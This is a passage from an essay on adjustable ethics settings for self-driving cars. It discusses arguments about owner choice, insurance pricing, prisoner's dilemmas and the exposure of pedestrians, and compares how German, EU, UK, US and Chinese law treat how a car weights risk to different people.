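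Contissa and colleagues seem to accept the owner's plea of necessity too quickly. They also discuss a case where the passenger is safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. A human driver may stay on course toward the pedestrians, because the law condemns killing someone more strongly than letting people die. Contissa and colleagues deny this excuse to someone who has set a knob, because she decided in advance. But a plea of necessity requires a present danger, so deciding in advance should weaken that plea too. When she sets the knob in her driveway, nothing is threatening her, just as nothing was threatening the programmer.

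Real choices involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. At position $x$, a passenger's life has weight $x$ and an outsider's has weight $1-x$. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the option with the lower result. The table shows the paper's four examples, in which swerving endangers only the passenger and staying on course endangers only a pedestrian.

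| Knob position | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that staying kills the pedestrian | Weighted harm (swerve, stay) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30, 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30, 0.28 | Stay |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095, 0.05 | Stay |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.020, 0.01 | Stay |

With the knob in the middle, the car would swerve every time. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept the last two choices. They would let each legal system decide how much selfishness is acceptable and hold a manufacturer liable for building a knob that goes beyond that limit.

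A knob position of $x$ corresponds to an occupant weight of $x/(1-x)$. In the three-manoeuvre example, the car takes the ditch up to an occupant weight of 1.2, or a knob position of about 0.545. It therefore already takes the ditch at 0.50, where everyone counts equally, and turning the knob from there to full altruism changes nothing. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.55 puts the danger back on the cyclist.

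### Paying for selfishness

Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. We can calculate the full price by assuming that an owner meets the three-manoeuvre situation once in a hundred years and that a severity of 1 costs $9.4 million, the value of a statistical life used earlier. An egoistic setting puts a risk of 12 on the cyclist, so an insurer that had to pay for all the harm would charge about $113 a year. The setting also cuts the owner's risk from 12 to 2, which is worth about $94 a year at the same rate.

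An owner who values her safety at the average figure would therefore leave the knob in the middle, while one who would pay more than 1.2 times the average would buy the egoistic setting. Full pricing gives most owners the same reasons as the total-risk rule. But it lets rich owners pay to put their own safety first, the inequality that troubled Berkey, and it compensates the cyclist only after the car has hit her.

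In practice the premium would probably be lower than the full price. Insurers pay what a court would award, which may be nothing if the cyclist caused the crash. The egoistic setting would then be cheap to insure in the cases where it does the most harm.

### Whose life is it?

The philosopher Jason Millar argues that owners should choose because their autonomy is at stake. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* presents his tunnel problem, in which a car must either hit a child or hit a wall and kill its own occupant. Millar considers this a deeply personal moral question, like a decision about end-of-life care. A doctor who made that decision without asking the patient would be acting paternalistically, and Millar thinks a designer who answers the tunnel problem for the driver does the same. The designer's choice could lead the car to kill a child even though its occupant would rather have died.

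That last point is strong, but the medical comparison supports only half of what Millar wants. A patient who refuses treatment risks her own life, whereas an occupant who chooses to hit the child is deciding about someone else's, and the child has as much claim to autonomy as the occupant does. Respect for autonomy is therefore a reason to let the occupant choose the wall, but it doesn't give her a right to choose the child.

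Even the altruistic half of the knob needs a condition. An owner can accept extra danger for herself, but not for a friend who hasn't agreed to it or a baby who can't. The car could limit these settings to trips when every occupant is an adult who has accepted them.

Autonomy also covers more than control of the vehicle. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by experts advising the European Commission, lists it as one of eight principles, alongside justice and solidarity. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* divides it into several dimensions, including control over driving tasks and the freedom to pursue a good life. These two can conflict, for example if owners in a town choose selfish settings and parents stop letting their children cycle to school. The owners' small gain in control then considerably reduces the children's freedom to pursue a good life.

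Manufacturers may also favor owner choice for a less principled reason. In IEET's *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin notes that a manufacturer offering an adjustable setting might hope to escape blame for hard decisions, since the customer made them. He cites a survey in which 44 percent of respondents preferred a personal setting and only 12 percent wanted the manufacturer to decide. But the manufacturer would still have to choose the range of settings and the default. Most buyers would probably never change the default, so it would determine how most cars behave.

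### Dials already on sale

Johannes Himmelreich, who called extreme dilemmas a distraction, asks who should decide how a car drives on an ordinary day. In *No wheel but a dial* (2022), he argues that the existing arguments for passenger settings and for mandatory settings both fail. He uses those arguments to identify what any good arrangement must achieve, then proposes a form of passenger setting that he thinks achieves it. Passengers differ in how they value time, comfort and caution, and a single driving style would ignore those differences.

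Carmakers already sell something similar in cars that still need a driver to watch the road. In 2021 Tesla offered users of its driver-assistance software three profiles: Chill, Average and Assertive. The Assertive profile followed other cars more closely and could roll through stop signs. Early in 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the rolling stops, after discussions with the US road safety agency. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often, and the agency asked the company for information about it.

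These profiles move risk between people, although nobody markets them as ethics settings. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), cutting the following distance from 2 seconds to 1.5 shortens the gap from 60 metres to 45. The person who picked the profile may get home sooner, but the driver in front shares the added danger of a rear-end crash and can't see which profile the car behind her is using.

It matters, then, who each choice could harm. A passenger can reasonably decide how gently the car accelerates, which route it takes, or whether to arrive late rather than brake hard, but a shorter gap to a cyclist is different because it puts the cyclist at risk. Himmelreich has discussed a passenger who is late for a meeting and wants to pay to override some of the car's safety features. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that whether she should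 pay is a moral question for her, while whether anyone may change a car's algorithm is a political question for the whole community.

### Why two owners both lose

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that owners would be better off if they could not choose the criterion. In their example, one car holds two people and another holds one, with everyone equally likely to be in any seat. In an emergency, one of the cars must give way. If both cars minimise deaths, the person alone dies, so each of the three has a one in three chance of dying. If each car protects its own occupants, the outcome depends on which car is in a position to choose. Two people die half the time and one dies otherwise, which averages 1.5 deaths and gives everyone a one in two chance of dying.

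Still, an owner has a reason to choose the selfish setting. The table gives invented yearly risks for two owners, with the first owner's risk listed first.

| | Second car minimises total risk | Second car is selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First car minimises total risk | 30, 30 | 45, 25 |
| First car is selfish | 25, 45 | 40, 40 |

If the second owner's car minimises total risk, the first owner can cut her own risk from 30 to 25 by choosing a selfish car. If the second owner's car is selfish, the same choice cuts her risk from 45 to 40. She therefore chooses a selfish car either way, and the second owner does the same for the same reason. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with a risk of 40 when they would have had 30 if both cars minimised total risk.

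A promise doesn't help, because each owner would gain by breaking it. Neighbours who met every day might learn to trust each other, but a driver on a motorway will probably never meet the same stranger again and can't punish him for his setting. Gogoll and Müller therefore want a law requiring every car to use the setting that minimises harm. The law would bring both owners from 40 down to 30, so each should vote for it out of self-interest, even though each would rather be exempt.

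### The pedestrian has no move

Both players in this game own cars. Someone who only walks can't choose a setting, so the game leaves out her risk, and including it can change the result.

In the table, an owner who turns selfish lowers her own risk by 5 and raises the other owner's by 15. Suppose instead that she raises the other owner's risk by only 3 and a pedestrian's by 12.

| | Each owner's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Total |
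| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cars minimise total risk | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Both cars are selfish | 28 | 44 | 100 |

The owners no longer face a dilemma. Each saves 5 by choosing the selfish setting and loses 3 when the other chooses it, so both prefer that every car use it. They would vote against the mandatory setting, and the pedestrian's risk would more than double.

Gogoll and Müller's argument is therefore sound for conflicts between cars but weak for conflicts between cars and pedestrians, who need the protection more. A better reason for a mandatory setting is that pedestrians bear a risk that others chose for their own benefit. This reason is about fairness, so it holds even if owners gain nothing.

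The law would also have to specify which measure of harm the setting uses. A mandatory setting could also create odd incentives. Gogoll and Müller concede that if cars spare the vehicle with more people in it, someone might pay companions to ride along as protection. They think this is very unlikely, and they welcome a milder effect, that people might share cars more often.

### Could a car have no setting at all?

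*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. It presents the problem as a trilemma, with programming no ethics setting into the car as the only plausible solution. The owner would then not have to decide in advance whom to endanger, and the state could not decide it for everyone.

The proposal makes sense for a feature that a planner can do without, such as a rule that compares people's ages. It doesn't work for the weights, because giving everyone a weight of 1 and braking by default are also settings.

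### The case for the manufacturer

Manufacturers' engineers know things that owners and legislators don't, such as how often the perception system misses a child at dusk and how far the car slides on wet leaves. They can also correct mistakes faster. If they found that the planner underestimated the danger of leaving the road, they could update the software within weeks, while a parliament might need years to amend a formula. Detailed legal weights could therefore make today's mistakes harder to correct. For example, a statute that prescribed the change-of-speed formula from the second section would prevent engineers from replacing it with a better one.

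bidt points out that companies can't avoid some role, since they have to program the principles behind a car's decisions before it drives.

The obvious objection is that companies sell cars and rides to the people inside. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push manufacturers towards protecting the passenger, who decides which car to buy or rent. The cyclist isn't a customer and can't take her business elsewhere. Nor could the industry easily agree to restrain itself. Gogoll and Müller doubt that carmakers around the world could settle on a common standard, particularly one their customers disliked. (Berkey's view of what a single firm owes when its competitors favour their occupants came up earlier.)

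Legal liability creates the opposite incentive, since a company that injures pedestrians has to pay them. But a planner designed to minimise payouts would not treat people equally. Many courts reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault. If a court would find the cyclist in the three-manoeuvre example 25 percent responsible, the company would owe her a quarter less, and braking in the lane would score 11 instead of 14. Leaving the road would still score 12, so the planner would brake in the lane and put the danger on the cyclist. Liability law would create a responsibility discount that no legislator had considered. Where damages depend on lost earnings, the planner would also protect a banker better than a pensioner.

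Manufacturers' expertise gives them authority over questions of fact, such as how likely a swerve is to succeed, but not over whether an occupant's life should count for more than a cyclist's. In principle, a regulator could easily separate the two by letting engineers build the severity and prediction models while requiring them to disclose the weights the car gives to different people and to test it in standard conflicts between an occupant and someone outside.

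### Who is "we"?

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues give a philosophical reason for letting a political process set the weights. In their view, morality starts from what I should do about other people's interests, while politics starts from what we should do about our shared ends. They call this view political minimalism because it prescribes no ultimate goal, such as order or freedom. Each community ranks its own ends, and politics is good if it achieves them.

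This explains why a sincere owner can't decide alone, but it helps less when a community chooses badly. If most voters drive and rank speed above cyclists' safety, then a law that lets cars pass closely is good politics by their standard. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that freedom and equality can be political values as well as moral ones, so a community could make equal protection one of its goals. But a minority needs that protection most when the majority hasn't chosen it, which is a reason to set some limits before anyone votes on the rest.

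### Germany

Germany was the first country to write such limits down. In 2016 its transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission that included lawyers, philosophers and engineers, and the commission published 20 rules in 2017. It required cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevented injury to people. It prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also said that no program could resolve a true choice between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical doubt.

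The rule on numbers is harder to interpret. The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reconciles the two by reasoning that if the programming lowers every road user's risk in the same way, it serves everyone's interests before anybody knows who the victims will be. This argument resembles Johann Frick's defence of the vaccine, and it has the same weakness when applied to people who always cycle.

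Another rule forbids those who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. It clearly protects someone on a café terrace, but whether it protects the two people in the oncoming car depends on what "involved" means, a question Hübner and White also left open.

The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers cars that drive without a driver in approved areas. Such a car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human lives, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

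Section 1e protects both occupants and people outside the car, without ranking them. It omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its rule about uninvolved people. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) therefore refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Giving occupants a weight of 1.25 isn't clearly illegal under the section, because being inside a car is hardly a personal characteristic. A manufacturer could argue that the same person gets the extra weight when riding in the car but not when walking.

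### The European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles. In an emergency, the car must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. As in Germany, it may not weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Unlike the German Act, the regulation also bars the car from putting its occupants' protection above that of people outside. Manufacturers should also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

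This rule answers Contissa and colleagues' question about how much selfishness the law should accept. It excludes absolute priority for occupants and, on the natural reading, any occupant weight above 1. In the three-manoeuvre example, a weight of 1.25 is enough to raise the cyclist's risk from 0 to 12, and it would be strange to say that this leaves her protection intact. The example counts against a reply a manufacturer might make, that a weight of 1.05 only settles close cases and subordinates nobody.

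The rule still allows a car to put people outside it first. A European knob could therefore turn from the middle towards altruism, but not towards egoism. The argument from autonomy supports roughly this range.

It remains unclear how the regulation treats vulnerability that comes from a personal characteristic. A cyclist is vulnerable because she has no vehicle around her, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is vulnerable because of her age. A car that gives the pedestrian more room because her bones break easily uses her age to estimate how badly she would be hurt, but it doesn't give her life more weight. The regulation would be clearer if it allowed cars to use personal characteristics to estimate injury and banned only using them to give some lives more weight than others.

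It is also unclear when the ban on using personal characteristics applies. The wording fits a crash in which someone will be hurt whatever the car does, but a car passing between a truck and a cyclist also poses a tiny, unavoidable risk to one or the other. If the ban covered only emergencies, a planner could still leave older cyclists less room in everyday driving.

The 2020 expert report goes further than the regulation by recommending that cars reduce the inequality between road users, for example by behaving more cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists so that they are as well protected as everyone else. That would justify giving pedestrians and cyclists extra weight, but manufacturers do not have to follow the report.

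### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, but does not address dilemmas. Officials will use the principles to judge whether a car is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these cars than without them.

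Both aims concern the overall level of safety. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would injure 900 people in cars and 100 cyclists, while self-driving cars would injure 300 people in cars and 130 cyclists. The roads would be safer overall, with total injuries falling from 1,000 to 430, but injuries to cyclists would rise by 30 percent. The Act doesn't by itself rule this out, although one might doubt that a careful driver would injure so many cyclists.

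The statement of principles could close the gap by requiring that no group of road users becomes less safe. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and says it aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It must consult before putting the statement to Parliament, which gives groups representing cyclists and pedestrians a chance to influence it that they don't have with a manufacturer's cost function.

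### The United Nations, the United States and China

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, whose rules many countries adopt, wrote Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation discussed earlier that sets conditions for swerving. The forum has since drafted a broader global regulation for self-driving systems and planned to vote on it in June 2026. The drafts require the manufacturer to demonstrate, through a documented safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. They don't specify how to divide reasonable risk between these two groups.

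American federal law has no rule about whom a self-driving car should protect. In its 2016 guidance, the road safety agency listed ethical considerations among 15 topics and asked companies to resolve conflicts between road users openly, with input from those affected. The agency dropped the ethics topic in its 2017 revision. Most binding federal crash standards concern belts, airbags and vehicle structure, which protect the people inside.

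More recent American measures deal with other matters. Companies must report crashes, and since 2025 the agency has been adapting its standards to cars without steering wheels or pedals. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require a safety case. States decide whether the cars may operate, and since July 2026 California police have been able to send companies notices of traffic violations. A rule that cars must yield at crosswalks protects pedestrians, but traffic law gives little guidance when every lawful manoeuvre puts somebody at risk. The manufacturer therefore largely decides the weights.

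China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on driving automation in July 2025. They put human life first and call for fairness, but they are only guidance for developers and don't specify how much weight each person's interests should get. Binding rules in Chinese cities are more specific about who pays for a crash. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the owner or manager of a driverless car is liable when the car is at fault, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This gives owners a reason to care how their cars affect other people, but designers still decide whether the car favors the occupant or the cyclist.

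### A ban on characteristics still permits counting

The table compares how the three most detailed laws treat several choices from earlier sections. The entries are based on the natural reading of each law, which no court has tested on these points.

| Design choice | Germany, section 1e | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UK Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare the young over the old | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
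| Spare five people over one | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Count an occupant as 1.25 people | Not clearly forbidden | Probably forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Count a jaywalker as half a person | Unclear | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Use a detector that misses more children | Not covered by the ban | Not covered by the ban | Depends on the safety principles |

The entry for jaywalkers is unclear because the bans seem to concern personal characteristics, and jaywalking is a behavior. A law about weights also doesn't cover detectors that miss some groups more often than others, so regulators would have to test detection separately for each group.

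The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so a car that swerves towards one adult to avoid five breaks neither the German nor the European ban. Germany's duty to reduce harm even favours counting people. A lawyer could object that the German constitution forbids the state to weigh lives against each other, since in 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. But in that case the state itself would have killed the passengers, whereas a planner's rule is set before anyone knows whom it will endanger.

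Neither law requires a car to count people correctly. In the three-manoeuvre example, a planner that counts both people in the oncoming car drives into the ditch, while one that counts the oncoming car as a single unit moves towards that car. Two manufacturers could sell cars in the same town that both ignore age and sex and give occupants no priority, but steer in opposite directions.
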